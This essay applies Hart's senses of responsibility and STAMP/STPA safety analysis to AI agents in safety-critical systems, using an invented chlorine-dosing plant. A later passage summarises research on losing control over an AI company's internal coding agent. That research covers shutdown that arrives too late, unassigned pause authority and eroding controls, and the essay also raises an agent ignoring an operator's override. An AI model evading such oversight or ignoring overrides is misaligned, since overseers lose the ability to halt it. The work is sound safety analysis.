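# Role Responsibility and Liability Responsibility for AI Agents in Safety-Critical Systems

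## Hart's four senses of responsibility and the idea of safety as control

Role-responsibility and liability-responsibility are two of the four senses of "responsible" that the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a place or office, such as a captain's duty for the safety of the ship. Liability-responsibility means being open to being punished, blamed or made to pay for an outcome. Causal responsibility means having been a cause of an outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame. Capacity-responsibility means having the abilities to understand, reason and control one's conduct, which a person must have to be blamed fairly.

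The distinction between role responsibility and liability responsibility matters in practice for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions themselves. Engineers can use such an agent in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people or damage the environment. They then list what the agent must do to keep the system safe and call these tasks its responsibilities, but no court can punish the agent or make it pay damages if it fails.

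In a hypothetical case, a town's water utility uses an AI agent to dose chlorine at its treatment plant. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water harmful to drink. A software firm supplied the agent, and a human operator monitors it from the control room along with the rest of the plant. One night the agent adds far too much chlorine, and some households fall ill. Several people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

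### The drunken sea captain

Hart published his classification as an article in 1967 and reprinted it a year later in *Punishment and Responsibility*. The article opens with a short story, which Karin Boxer quotes in full in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. X, a ship's captain, was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the exceptional winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart ends by saying that X is morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children. Hart conceded that the story had a "stylistically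 horrible clarity".

The captain's duty to passengers and crew is his role-responsibility. In Hart's definition, a person who occupies a distinctive place or office in a social organisation is responsible for the specific duties attached to it, which are to look after the welfare of others or to advance the organisation's aims. Hart was less sure which of a role's duties count as responsibilities, and guessed that the more extensive ones do. He used "role" loosely. If two friends go mountaineering and agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role-responsibility in his sense, although neither holds an office. An assignment can therefore be enough, with or without the agreement of the person who receives it. The assignments Hart had in mind went to persons, however, so it does not follow that an engineer creates a role-responsibility by allocating a job to a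 machine.

When the captain blames the storms, he uses "responsible for" in its causal sense, to mean only "a cause of". Storms, animals, omissions and standing conditions can all be responsible in this sense. Hart noticed that the tense of the verb often shows which sense is meant. To say that a living person *was* responsible for an accident is to make a causal statement, while to say that she *is* responsible for it is to make a statement about liability. The test applies fairly well to the water plant. "The agent was responsible for the overdose" may be plainly true, as it might be of a stuck valve, but "The agent is responsible for the overdose" is a different and much more doubtful claim.

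The doctors' opinion concerns capacity-responsibility. Hart listed the capacities as "understanding, reasoning, and control of conduct". A person must be able to grasp what law or morality requires, deliberate and reach a decision about it, and act on that decision. Illness can impair these abilities without destroying them, so capacity comes in degrees. Hart treated it as a psychological fact about a person, not a legal status.

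The legal philosopher John Gardner thought this last step was wrong. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) took Hart's capacities to be at bottom one ability, the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, however poor. Suppose A hits B, and B topples over and knocks C down. It makes little sense to ask B for his reasons, since he was only a falling object at that moment. Suppose instead that A's blow provokes B, who mistakes C for A and knocks him down. Now it is apt to ask B why he did it, even if his answer is a bad one. Being a proper target of such a demand, before any question of sanction, is usually called answerability. Hart thought the moral importance of the capacities depended on how people happen to understand morality, but Gardner held that a being's ability to use reasons is already enough to make it apt for others to expect them.

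Gardner maintained that no legislature can confer this ability on anything that lacks it. The law can instruct officials to treat someone as if he had the ability, but that is a legal fiction. A statute or a contract can, however, impose liability, shift it to someone else or take it away. A parliament could therefore attach liabilities to an AI agent at the water plant by statute, but the statute would not give the agent the ability, and a liability that presupposed it would rest on a legal fiction.

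The verdicts at the end of Hart's story concern liability-responsibility, which has a legal and a moral form. The captain can be punished by one court and ordered to pay by another, and he can also be morally blamed. Hart first equated this kind of responsibility with liability, but later dropped the equation as too simple. In his revised account, a person is liability-responsible when he meets a certain range of the conditions for liability, mainly psychological ones, assuming all the others are met. For example, the captain can be punished only if the law forbids what he did, but a court deciding whether he was responsible examines such things as his state of mind and his connection with the wreck, not whether the law forbids the act. Moral liability-responsibility has the same structure, with blameworthiness in place of punishment.

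Gardner found the word "liability" both too wide and too narrow for this sense of responsibility. An insurer may be liable to pay for storm damage to a house although nobody did anything wrong, and Hart would have put that payment under role-responsibility. Similarly, if the utility's insurer compensates the households that drank the water, the payment settles who bears the cost but may leave open whose failure it was.

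Hart's tale also says that the captain behaved "irresponsibly" throughout the voyage and that his career showed he was not a responsible person. Hart explained this use in terms of roles, since a responsible person takes his duties seriously and makes real efforts to fulfil them. Boxer argues that it is a separate sense. A person can be legally responsible for cargo, but "legally responsible" cannot be used to praise a parent. The opposite of "responsible" in this sense is "irresponsible", whereas the opposite of having a role-responsibility is merely not having it. Moreover, a person can behave irresponsibly only if he was already responsible for something. Her grammatical evidence is good, but this sense helps little in deciding who held a duty or who must pay, so the discussion below leaves it aside.

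### A later list without capacity

Writers on AI have mostly adapted Hart's scheme. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), by engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, analyses statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor may be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution. Its four senses of responsibility, which are not the same four as Hart's, are causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability-responsibility and moral responsibility.

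| Sense | In Hart's story | In the York list |
|---|---|---|
| Role-responsibility | The captain's duty for the safety of passengers and crew | Kept, and divided into tasks, moral duties and legal duties |
| Causal responsibility | The drinking, or the storms, as a cause of the loss | Kept, and placed first as the most general sense |
| Capacity-responsibility | The doctors' opinion that he was responsible for his actions | Left out as a sense, and assumed for people |
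| Liability-responsibility, legal form | The criminal and civil verdicts | Kept as a sense of its own |
| Liability-responsibility, moral form | Moral responsibility for the deaths | Moved to a separate sense, moral responsibility |

Porter and colleagues follow the philosopher Gary Watson in dividing moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An outcome is morally attributable to an actor who caused it through voluntary agency and could reasonably have foreseen it, so that asking for the actor's reasons makes sense. The actor is also morally accountable if he fell short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care for others, and therefore deserves resentment or blame. Attributability is close to what Gardner had in mind. Including it corrects a weakness in Hart's list, which goes almost directly from having the capacities to being open to sanction.

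The separate heading also has a drawback, because "moral responsibility" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who says the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine is talking about an obligation, not about whether anyone deserves blame for something already done. In Hart's terms, this claim is much closer to role-responsibility. The sentence "the utility has a moral responsibility for the water" can therefore refer to the utility's duty regarding the next batch of water or to its blame for the last one.

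Porter and colleagues explain why they leave out capacity. They regard it as a basic criterion for holding a natural person morally responsible, and in most cases liable, and they assume that the people in their framework meet it. This assumption is sensible for a method that traces harm back to designers, managers and firms, but it leaves no place to ask about the capacity of the AI system itself, the one actor whose capacity nobody can take for granted. They start from the premises that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system and that they are not moral agents, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The second premise may well be right, but it is a claim about what AI systems can do, which is the kind of claim Hart's capacity sense is meant to examine.

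*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* shares its scheme with *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for AI-based safety-critical systems, which also uses role, causal, legal and moral responsibility and allows the actor to be an AI-based system. Outside the York group, the revised version of *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and human-AI military teams, also omits capacity. It reproduces the five types from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI of July 2023: causal, moral, legal, role and virtue. Virtue responsibility, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation, restores the praising sense from Hart's tale.

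It is also disputed whether a role requires mental capacities at all. Cane, in *Role Responsibility*, argues that the role-responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical and mental capacity. If he is right, the captain is a slightly misleading model, because a captain obviously needs a sober and sane mind to be qualified for command. A ministry or a regulator holds its responsibilities because somebody gave it powers. This leaves a little room for non-human role-holders, although a ministry has people inside it who can read the rules and answer for what it did.

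The senses also depend on one another, though the York papers do not quite agree on how. Porter and colleagues make causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability and of moral attributability, and breach of a legal duty a condition of liability in negligence. *What's my role?* is more cautious about causation, and notes that one can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The standard case is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong. The two positions are compatible if liability requires only that the defendant, or someone for whom the defendant answers, caused the harm. That weaker rule is the safer one to use, and under it one party can be liable for harm that another caused, as already happens in ordinary law.

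### Safety as a matter of control

Safety engineers came to their own use of "responsibility" by trying to explain accidents in systems full of software. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control and not only of preventing component failure. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains the thinking behind STAMP for readers who work on AI. In this view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system, including its people and institutions, and can't be found by inspecting the parts one at a time. Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It is insufficient because, for example, a pump that always delivers the dose it is ordered to deliver is perfectly reliable but could still poison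 a town if the order is wrong.

The analysis starts from hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Water leaving the plant with far too much chlorine is a hazard even if nobody drinks it. Each hazard yields a safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to avoid the hazard. One constraint for the water plant is that the chlorine in the outgoing water must stay between a lower and an upper limit.

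In STAMP, a controller enforces the constraint. The controller may be a person, an organisation, a program or an AI agent. At the plant, the AI agent sends a command to the dosing pump, which adds chlorine to the water. A sensor downstream measures the chlorine concentration and returns the reading as feedback. The agent uses the reading to update its process model, which is its estimate of the state of the water, and uses that model to choose the next command. Dobbe says this control loop needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A human controller who supervises automation also needs a model of how the automation behaves.

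Leveson holds that accidents often happen when the controller's process model does not match the process. Suppose a maintenance crew moves the plant's sensor further down the pipe and nobody tells the agent. Each reading now describes water that passed the pump twenty minutes earlier, but the agent still assumes a two-minute delay. It sees a low reading, raises the dose, sees no improvement and raises it again. By the time the first high reading arrives, a long stretch of overdosed water is already on its way to the town. The pump and sensor worked, and the agent's arithmetic was correct given its outdated process model.

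Errors of control can take other forms. The agent might give an unsafe command, fail to give one that safety requires, give the right command too early or too late, or continue a command for too long or stop it too soon. All of these errors can occur when every component is working properly, so the usual search for a broken part may find nothing.

Dobbe illustrates the difference with a fatal crash. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot feature switched on drove into a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers. It also found that the car's design permitted long periods of disengagement from the driving task, and that the automation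 was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so. On those findings, the crash could have happened without the automation malfunctioning. The system lacked a constraint, which Dobbe suggests might have been either to make crossing trucks detectable or to confine the automation to situations where its errors cannot lead to hazardous conditions.

Controllers are arranged in layers. The human operator at the water plant can override the AI agent, the utility's managers set the operator's procedures, and a regulator sets rules for the utility, with reports and alarms going back up. Engineers call this arrangement a control structure, and STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, uses it to work out what each controller must do so that the constraints hold. These are the controller's responsibilities, which STPA assigns to both software and people.

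Porter and colleagues count STAMP among the safety models that center on causation, while Dobbe presents it as an alternative to explaining accidents by causes. They disagree mostly about what "cause" should mean. Dobbe objects to explaining an accident as a single chain of events that ends in a "root cause", often a technical fault or an operator's mistake. Hart's causal sense does not need such a chain, and in the York version an actor only has to be *a* cause, not the only or most important one. A missing constraint can be a cause, and so can a manager who never required the maintenance crew to report a moved sensor.

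### One word, two uses

The engineers at the water plant might write in their safety documents that the AI agent is responsible for keeping chlorine within the limits. They would mean that the agent has this function, that the constraint depends on the agent performing it, and that some other part of the system has to take over if the agent stops. After the overdose, a lawyer for the households would read the same sentence and look for a party that owed a duty, broke it and can pay. She would not find one there, because the law reserves liability for natural or corporate persons, and the agent is neither.

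Porter and colleagues deal with the conflict by allowing AI systems to have tasks but no legal or moral duties. They also warn that talking about transferring moral duties to a machine can help people and firms avoid their own. The warning is fair, because a utility that says "the agent was responsible" after an accident may be making a true claim about what caused it while hoping that customers take it as a claim about who is liable.

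Still, the engineers wrote their sentence before anything went wrong, and it sets out what the agent must do, much as a captain's orders do. It is therefore not a causal statement, and in that respect it resembles Hart's role-responsibility. But Hart's role-responsibilities are duties, which their holders can breach, and the captain who breached his had to stand trial. Either "responsible" means much less in the safety document than it does on a ship, or the plant has given a safety duty to an agent that no one can hold to account for breaching it.

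## How a control structure gives a controller its safety responsibilities

Engineers derive a responsibility such as "the agent is responsible for keeping chlorine within the limits" by starting with the outcomes they want to avoid and working down to what each part of the system has to do. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out this procedure in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide for engineers starting to use STPA on real projects. Their main worked example is the wheel brakes of an airliner.

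### From a loss to a safety constraint

First, the people with a stake in the system agree on which losses count. A loss involves something they value. Leveson and Thomas list death and injury, as well as damage to the aircraft, pollution and a failed mission.

The engineers then draw a boundary around the parts of the system over which they have some control, and look for hazards inside it. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, and may not control the distance to the nearest town, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. The escape is therefore the hazard, and the deaths that may follow are the loss. A hazard also has to describe the state of the whole system. Brake failure is only one possible cause of a hazard, and engineers who list it as a hazard may overlook cases where an aircraft fails to slow down even though its brakes work.

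One hazard in the example is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Preventing this requires control over deceleration, acceleration and steering, so Leveson and Thomas divide the hazard into those three categories. They list three problems with deceleration. The aircraft may slow down too little after landing, after an abandoned takeoff or while taxiing. It may slow down unevenly and swing toward other objects. Or it may slow down after passing V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon a takeoff.

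Turning these hazards into safety constraints takes little more than inverting them:

- SC-6.1: The aircraft must decelerate within a set number of seconds of landing or abandoning a takeoff, and at no less than a set rate.
- SC-6.2: Uneven deceleration must not cause a loss of directional control or take the aircraft off the runway, taxiway or apron.
- SC-6.3: The aircraft must not decelerate after V1 during takeoff.

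Engineers can fill in the constraints' numerical values later. Some constraints apply only once a hazard has occurred. For example, if two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, there must be a way to detect this and prevent a collision.

None of these constraints specifies who has to act. An aircraft could satisfy SC-6.1 with wheel brakes, reverse thrust or both. Leveson and Thomas leave this open on purpose, because choosing a solution this early could keep the engineers from seeing a better one.

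### One list for the brakes, the computer and the crew

In the second step, the engineers model the control structure and decide what each entity in it must do so that together they enforce the safety constraints. Leveson and Thomas describe these assigned responsibilities as a refinement of the constraints. In the braking example, the entities are the physical brakes, a brake computer (the Brake System Control Unit) and the flight crew.

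| Entity | Assigned responsibility | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Physical brakes | R-1: Slow the wheels when the computer or the crew commands it | SC-6.1 |
| Brake computer | R-2: Apply the brakes when the crew requests it | SC-6.1 |
| Brake computer | R-3: Pulse the brakes in a skid | SC-6.2 |
| Brake computer | R-4: Brake automatically after landing or an abandoned takeoff | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-5: Decide when the aircraft needs braking | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
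| Flight crew | R-6: Choose automatic, normal or manual braking | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-7: Set up the computer in advance | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-8: Monitor the braking and, if it malfunctions, disable the computer and brake by hand | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

The brakes in the first row issue no commands, so they are not a controller, yet they have a responsibility in the same list and format as the pilots. Being on the list therefore means that at least one safety constraint depends on what the entity does, and it doesn't require the entity to understand or choose anything.

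The verbs do differ, however. The brakes and the computer "slow", "pulse" and "apply", mostly in response to a trigger, while the crew "decide", "choose" and "monitor". Leveson and Thomas explain this with a hierarchy of goals. The computer has the narrow job of braking when it detects a landing. The crew have wider goals, such as avoiding a rough landing, and supervise the computer as one of many ways to achieve them. Air traffic controllers are higher in the hierarchy and keep many aircraft apart. AI agents do not fit this division as easily. An agent that works out for itself how much chlorine the water needs has a responsibility much more like R-5 than R-2, and in the braking example only people have responsibilities of that kind.

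### Commands, feedback and the ways control goes wrong

The rest of the design follows from the responsibilities. To carry out R-8, the crew need a command that turns the computer off, and the computer must report its faults so that they know when it is malfunctioning. The computer can carry out R-3 only if its process model includes whether the aircraft is skidding, which requires feedback such as the speed of each wheel. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can itself expose serious flaws, such as a controller that has to choose between commands without the information to choose safely, or one that receives information but cannot act on it. An engineer can thus find fault with an assignment before any accident, by showing that the entity lacks the means to perform it.

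In the third step the engineers look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Each entry names the controller, the command and the context, and the context must describe actual conditions rather than the controller's beliefs about them. In the example, one entry is that the automatic braking function brakes during a normal takeoff. The engineers invert this into a constraint on the controller, that the function must not brake during a normal takeoff. An analyst who stopped at the original list of responsibilities would have missed this prohibition, since the only entry there that served the constraint about braking after V1 was R-5, which was for the crew.

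An entry stays in this analysis even if a safeguard exists. The crew may be able to brake by hand when the computer fails to, but Leveson and Thomas still list the computer's failure because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard also fails. At the water plant, the analysis would likewise include the agent's overdoses even though the operator can override the agent.

In the fourth step, analysts identify why a controller might give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. For example, the brake computer might fail to brake after touchdown because the anti-skid function has briefly stopped the wheels and the computer's process model now shows the aircraft at rest. It might also fail to brake because the wheels slide over a wet runway without turning, so it receives no sign that the aircraft has landed.

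Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case, an accident in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing and are dangerous in the air, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Without the reversers, this accelerated the aircraft, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. On their account, no part of the aircraft had broken.

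### Control without obedience

A control structure shows who can command whom, and Leveson and Thomas warn against reading it as showing who will comply. An arrow from air traffic control to the flight crew means only that the design includes a way to send instructions. The radio may fail, the controller may send the wrong instruction or none at all, and the pilots may not follow a correct one. Pilots can disobey air traffic control, and should, when the safety of the flight requires it. Even then, air traffic control keeps its authority over the pilots, and they gain none over air traffic control.

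Much the same holds for an assigned responsibility. An engineer who writes R-3 next to the brake computer is setting what counts as a failure, not predicting that the computer will pulse the brakes in every skid. If it doesn't, the responsibility still applies. A legal duty also stays in force when its holder ignores it, so the two are alike in at least this respect, whether or not an assignment to a machine can be a duty.

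This is useful for AI agents because engineers can assign a responsibility to an agent without trusting it. They then have to analyse what happens if the agent ignores the operator's override, just as they analyse what happens if the override signal never reaches the agent.

### Authority and accountability

An entity's vertical position in a control structure shows what it controls and has authority over. The braking example does not show accountability, because it links each responsibility to a constraint and none to a person who has to explain a failure.

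However, Leveson (2011) ties responsibility to accountability when she writes about how organisations manage safety. Her chapter on the subject in *Engineering a Safer World* lists the responsibilities that a company should assign, from setting safety policy to investigating accidents, and adds that each "assumes the need for associated authority and accountability". She also writes that each component of the system that protects drinking water in Ontario, a real system much like the invented water plant, must have appropriate responsibility, authority and accountability for its part. The federal government has to see that a working public health system exists, and the province has to set up regulators and oversee them. The local utilities have to apply adequate doses of chlorine, measure how much remains in the water, and take further steps if they find bacteria.

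All the components she describes there are institutions, whose officials can explain what they did. It is much harder to see what accountability would mean for a dosing pump, and her general account of control does not require it. Accountability is not among the four elements of a control loop that Dobbe adopted. Leveson applies one of those elements, the process model, to any controller, "human or automated". A thermostat is therefore a controller, even though its model may need to contain little more than the current and desired temperatures and nobody holds it accountable.

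STAMP thus requires every controller to have a defined function and the means to perform it, but it doesn't require every controller to be accountable. People assign accountability when they organise the system, and Leveson does not settle who should be accountable when the controller is a machine. She advises that an organisation will probably have to split up its responsibilities, with one group carrying out the work and others above it supervising or overseeing. This advice can be read to allow an AI agent to do the work if an accountable person or body oversees it, in which case the control structure would have to include that person or body by name. This reading is better than taking her remark about "each component" to mean that a machine must not hold any safety responsibility, because that would also exclude the brake computer.

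Leveson also does not equate accountability with punishment, except for gross negligence and disregard for other people's safety. She considers blame harmful to safety because people who fear it stop reporting problems. She cites the 2005 derailment on Japan's Fukuchiyama line, in which 106 passengers and the driver died. The driver was on the phone trying to make sure that nobody would report him for a minor infraction, and he did not slow down for a curve. The accident shows how fear of a sanction can distract a controller, though one accident cannot show that sanctions do more harm than good. As an alternative, she reports safety researcher Sidney Dekker's proposal to define accountability as responsibility for finding solutions to the design problems behind the mistakes.

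If Dekker is right, being unable to punish an AI agent matters less for safety than it first seems. But the agent would still be poorly suited to being accountable, because whoever finds the solution also needs the authority to carry it out. An agent might report that its sensor is unreliable, but a manager has to pay for a second one.

Leveson and Thomas also warn against two mistakes in distributing responsibility. The first is to make everyone responsible for safety, because then, they write, nobody is. The American intercontinental missile programme learned this in the 1950s, when it assigned safety to no one in particular and had many incidents, especially where subsystems met. The second is to push responsibility down to the lowest level because people there know the details. They know their own part but not the others, so they cannot foresee how the parts will interact. This applies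 quite strongly to an AI agent at the bottom of a control structure, which may have all the readings from its sensor but no information about who last cleaned it.

### The water plant

The water plant is an invented example, and so are its numbers. The loss to avoid is that people fall ill from the water. There are two hazards: water leaves the plant with more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre (H-1), or with less than 0.5 (H-2). Inverted, they give two constraints:

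- SC-1: The outgoing water must contain no more than 4 mg/L.
- SC-2: It must contain at least 0.5 mg/L.

A third covers the case in which prevention has failed:

- SC-3: If water outside these limits leaves the plant, the plant must detect it and keep it from reaching households.

The utility's engineers divide the work among three controllers.

| Controller | Assigned responsibility | Constraints |
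|---|---|---|
| AI agent | A-1: Set the chlorine dose so that the water stays within the limits | SC-1, SC-2 |
| AI agent | A-2: Show the operator the dose and the sensor reading, and raise an alarm if the reading leaves the limits | SC-1, SC-2, SC-3 |
| Shift operator | O-1: Watch the dose and the reading during the shift | SC-1, SC-2 |
| Shift operator | O-2: Override the agent and set the dose by hand if the agent malfunctions | SC-1, SC-2 |
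| Shift operator | O-3: Stop the outflow if the chlorine leaves the limits | SC-3 |
| Software firm | F-1: Validate the agent before it goes into service and after every update | SC-1, SC-2 |
| Software firm | F-2: Maintain and calibrate the chlorine sensor | SC-1, SC-2, SC-3 |

The agent aims for a reading of 2 mg/L. Deposits build up on the sensor, slowly for some weeks and then quickly in a single night, so that it shows a smaller and smaller fraction *k* of the true concentration. Whenever the reading drops, the agent raises the dose until the sensor shows 2 mg/L again, and the water then contains 2/*k* mg/L. At *k* = 0.8 that is 2.5 mg/L, which does no harm. At *k* = 0.5 the water reaches the limit of 4 mg/L. On the night when the households fall ill, *k* is 0.2 and the water contains 10 mg/L, while the display in the control room still shows 2.

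It is hard to say who failed to do what the list requires. The agent failed at A-1, because the water left the limits. It fully carried out A-2, because the reading it had to monitor stayed within them. The operator saw a normal reading and a rising dose. O-2 requires him to step in if the agent malfunctions, but it did not malfunction in any ordinary sense. F-2 requires the firm to maintain the sensor but sets no interval for cleaning or calibration, so the firm may argue that maintenance was not yet due.

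In STPA's format, the unsafe control action is: "The AI agent raises the dose while the outgoing water already contains more than 4 mg/L." The agent had no reading that could have revealed this. Leveson and Thomas would still reject the wording "while the agent wrongly estimates that the concentration is low", because a faulty process model is a cause of the unsafe action and belongs in the fourth step. In that step the engineers must also explain why the model was faulty, and the *Handbook* lists sensor degradation over time as a possible explanation.

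An analysis carried that far before the accident would probably have added responsibilities to the plant's list, which gives nobody the job of checking the sensor against anything else. Someone could have been assigned to compare the dose with the reading, since a dose that keeps rising while the reading stays the same is suspicious in itself. The operator could also have tested a sample by hand on each shift. For a related reason, the Ontario system combines a measurement of the remaining chlorine, which gives a quick sign of possible contamination, with laboratory analysis of water samples, which is slower but more accurate.

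The firm's double role is also a weakness, because it validates the agent it sells and maintains the sensor the agent depends on. Leveson describes a different arrangement in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began in 1963 after the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third body enforces the requirements and can challenge both the managers and the authority. When Leveson wrote, nearly fifty years later, the Navy had not lost a submarine that held the programme's certificate, though the programme did many other things that may have contributed to this record. At the water plant, the only check on the firm is the operator's display, which shows figures from the firm's own agent and the sensor the firm maintains.

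### Responsibilities without a named holder

Anyone with the plant's documents can check its list of safety responsibilities for gaps. When AI companies use AI agents in their own work, outsiders have to reconstruct the agents' list from whatever the companies publish.

Two groups of researchers have recently applied Leveson's methods to the loss of control over AI. In *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, since it acts on other things while people monitor and direct it. The chlorine agent, for example, controls the pump and is controlled by the operator. The researchers mainly offer a set of prompts that help engineers find causes of lost control, and they try the prompts out on a system of AI agents that monitors chats for an intelligence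 agency. The prompts cover only a simple type of control system, and the researchers have not fully addressed some cases, including those in which humans and AI share the role of controller. A plant whose operator can take over the dosing is close to such a case.

Missing responsibilities are a central finding of *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). They studied a coding agent that an AI company uses internally to change its own software. The company is a composite based on the published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports of real developers and on laws such as California's SB 53. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Their model has fifteen active controllers: five AI systems, four technical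 mechanisms such as access controls, and six human roles.

The finding about responsibilities comes from STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a relative of STPA that examines a description of how an organisation intends to run a system and looks for missing pieces. The published record is fairly detailed on monitoring, access control and code review, but much thinner on who is in charge of them. Four control actions have no named executor:

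- maintaining the policy on access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising the results every quarter;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system;
- reporting incidents.

Carlucci and colleagues find the second especially telling because the law already requires the assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to verify them.

A similar gap exists one level up. The sources describe four mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent, including a sandbox and a list of permitted commands, but they do not specify who writes the rules. Reviewers check each software change separately, and the sources identify no one responsible for checking the changes' combined effect. The sources also identify someone who can expand the agent's deployment, temporarily and before a full audit, but no one who can reduce it. In the water plant example, the documents would identify who can put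 the agent in charge of more pumps but not who holds O-2.

Carlucci and colleagues caution that the gaps are in the public record, since the companies may well have people in all these positions without having published the fact. They also say that other analysts might draw the control structure differently, and that they used language models to help with parts of the work. Their method still has an advantage over a looser review. A control action needs someone to perform it, so a document that describes the action but not who performs it is incomplete on its own terms.

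Their separate STPA analysis, which places the agent between a software engineer and the company's code in the control structure, found a different kind of problem. The safety team may give the shutdown command only after the agent has produced harmful output. This can happen even when everyone recognises the danger, for example because the decision has to pass through a slow procedure or the warning is waiting in a queue. Such delays occur in practice. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents takes about 30 minutes to review their activity. A formal override may therefore come too late to prevent harm, as would O-2 if the operator learned of the overdose from the first patients.

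Carlucci and colleagues used a third method to study how controls weaken in ordinary use, and found a close counterpart to the drifting sensor. Exceptions to the rules pile up, people remove alarms that have never caught a real problem, and the number of changes grows while the number of reviewers does not. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but they all weaken control, and unless someone is in charge of the rules, nobody has the task of noticing this.

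One proposal is for companies to publish summary figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, goes further. Its certifiers accept only verifiable statements of fact, and without that evidence it does not matter who did the work or how well. By that standard, a company that had privately given someone the authority to pause its agents would still have to produce a record of it.

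## Tasks, legal duties and moral duties: which an AI agent can be given

In the water plant's documents, the engineers assign A-1 to the AI agent: set the chlorine dose so that the water stays within the limits. This could be a job, an obligation or both, which Porter and colleagues distinguish by dividing role-responsibility into tasks, legal duties and moral duties. A task is a job or function that someone assigns to a role. Engineers usually define an AI system's tasks, sometimes with advice from the people it will affect. A legal duty is an obligation set by law, such as the duty in the EU's AI Act to assess a high-risk AI system's conformity before deployment. A moral duty is a moral requirement, such as people's duty not to harm others without justification and, sometimes, to help them.

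A real captain's job description mixes all three. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which operates research ships, lists a vessel master's responsibilities in a written procedure. One task is to accomplish the objective of each cruise, as the institution's director defines it in a letter. The master also has to comply with the laws of navigation and the statutes that regulate ships, and would have to do so even if the procedure left this out. The safe day-to-day operation of the vessel is probably a task, a legal duty and a moral duty, because a master who neglects it fails at the job, may break the law and wrongs the people on board. There is little need for the procedure to separate these, since one person has all the responsibilities and can answer for them.

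At the water plant, different parties hold the task and the duties, and whether a duty was breached depends on what it requires. Under a duty of care, an actor must do what a reasonable person performing the same function would do. An absolute duty must be met whatever the effort, time or cost. If the town's utility had an absolute duty to keep chlorine below 4 mg/L, it breached that duty on the night the water contained 10 mg/L, however careful its staff had been. If it had only a duty of care, a court would ask whether a reasonable utility would have checked the sensor.

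A utility also owes its duty of care to particular people, here the households that drink the water. The agent does not owe A-1 to anyone in this sense. If it fails to do the task, whether anyone has breached a duty depends on who was obliged to make sure that the agent did it properly. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, makes a similar distinction. An actor that is responsible for a task should bring about the result itself, whereas an actor with an obligation should fulfil its supervisory duties in the process. The chlorine agent has the task of setting the dose, and the utility has an obligation to see that the dose is right, even though its managers do not set it themselves.

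### Why an AI system holds only tasks

Porter and colleagues illustrate their division with a fictional accident at sea. A crewless cargo ship is on course to hit another vessel when it loses its connection to the remote operator on shore, and its AI-based collision-avoidance system takes over. Heavy rain and salt on the camera lenses have degraded the images, so the system does not identify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision. In their model, the collision-avoidance system has only tasks, which it failed to perform. They assume for the example that six other parties had legal duties to prevent what happened: the remote operator, the ship's owner, the ship's manufacturer, the maker of the sensors, the developer of the AI system and the communications provider.

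Porter and colleagues rule out legal duties for AI systems because they are not legal persons, and moral duties because they are not voluntary actors. The legal reason is sound under current law, and legal scholars generally oppose changing the law. But this reason does not depend on what the agent can do. A company is a legal person although it has no mind apart from the minds of the people in it, and a parliament could give the chlorine agent the same status.

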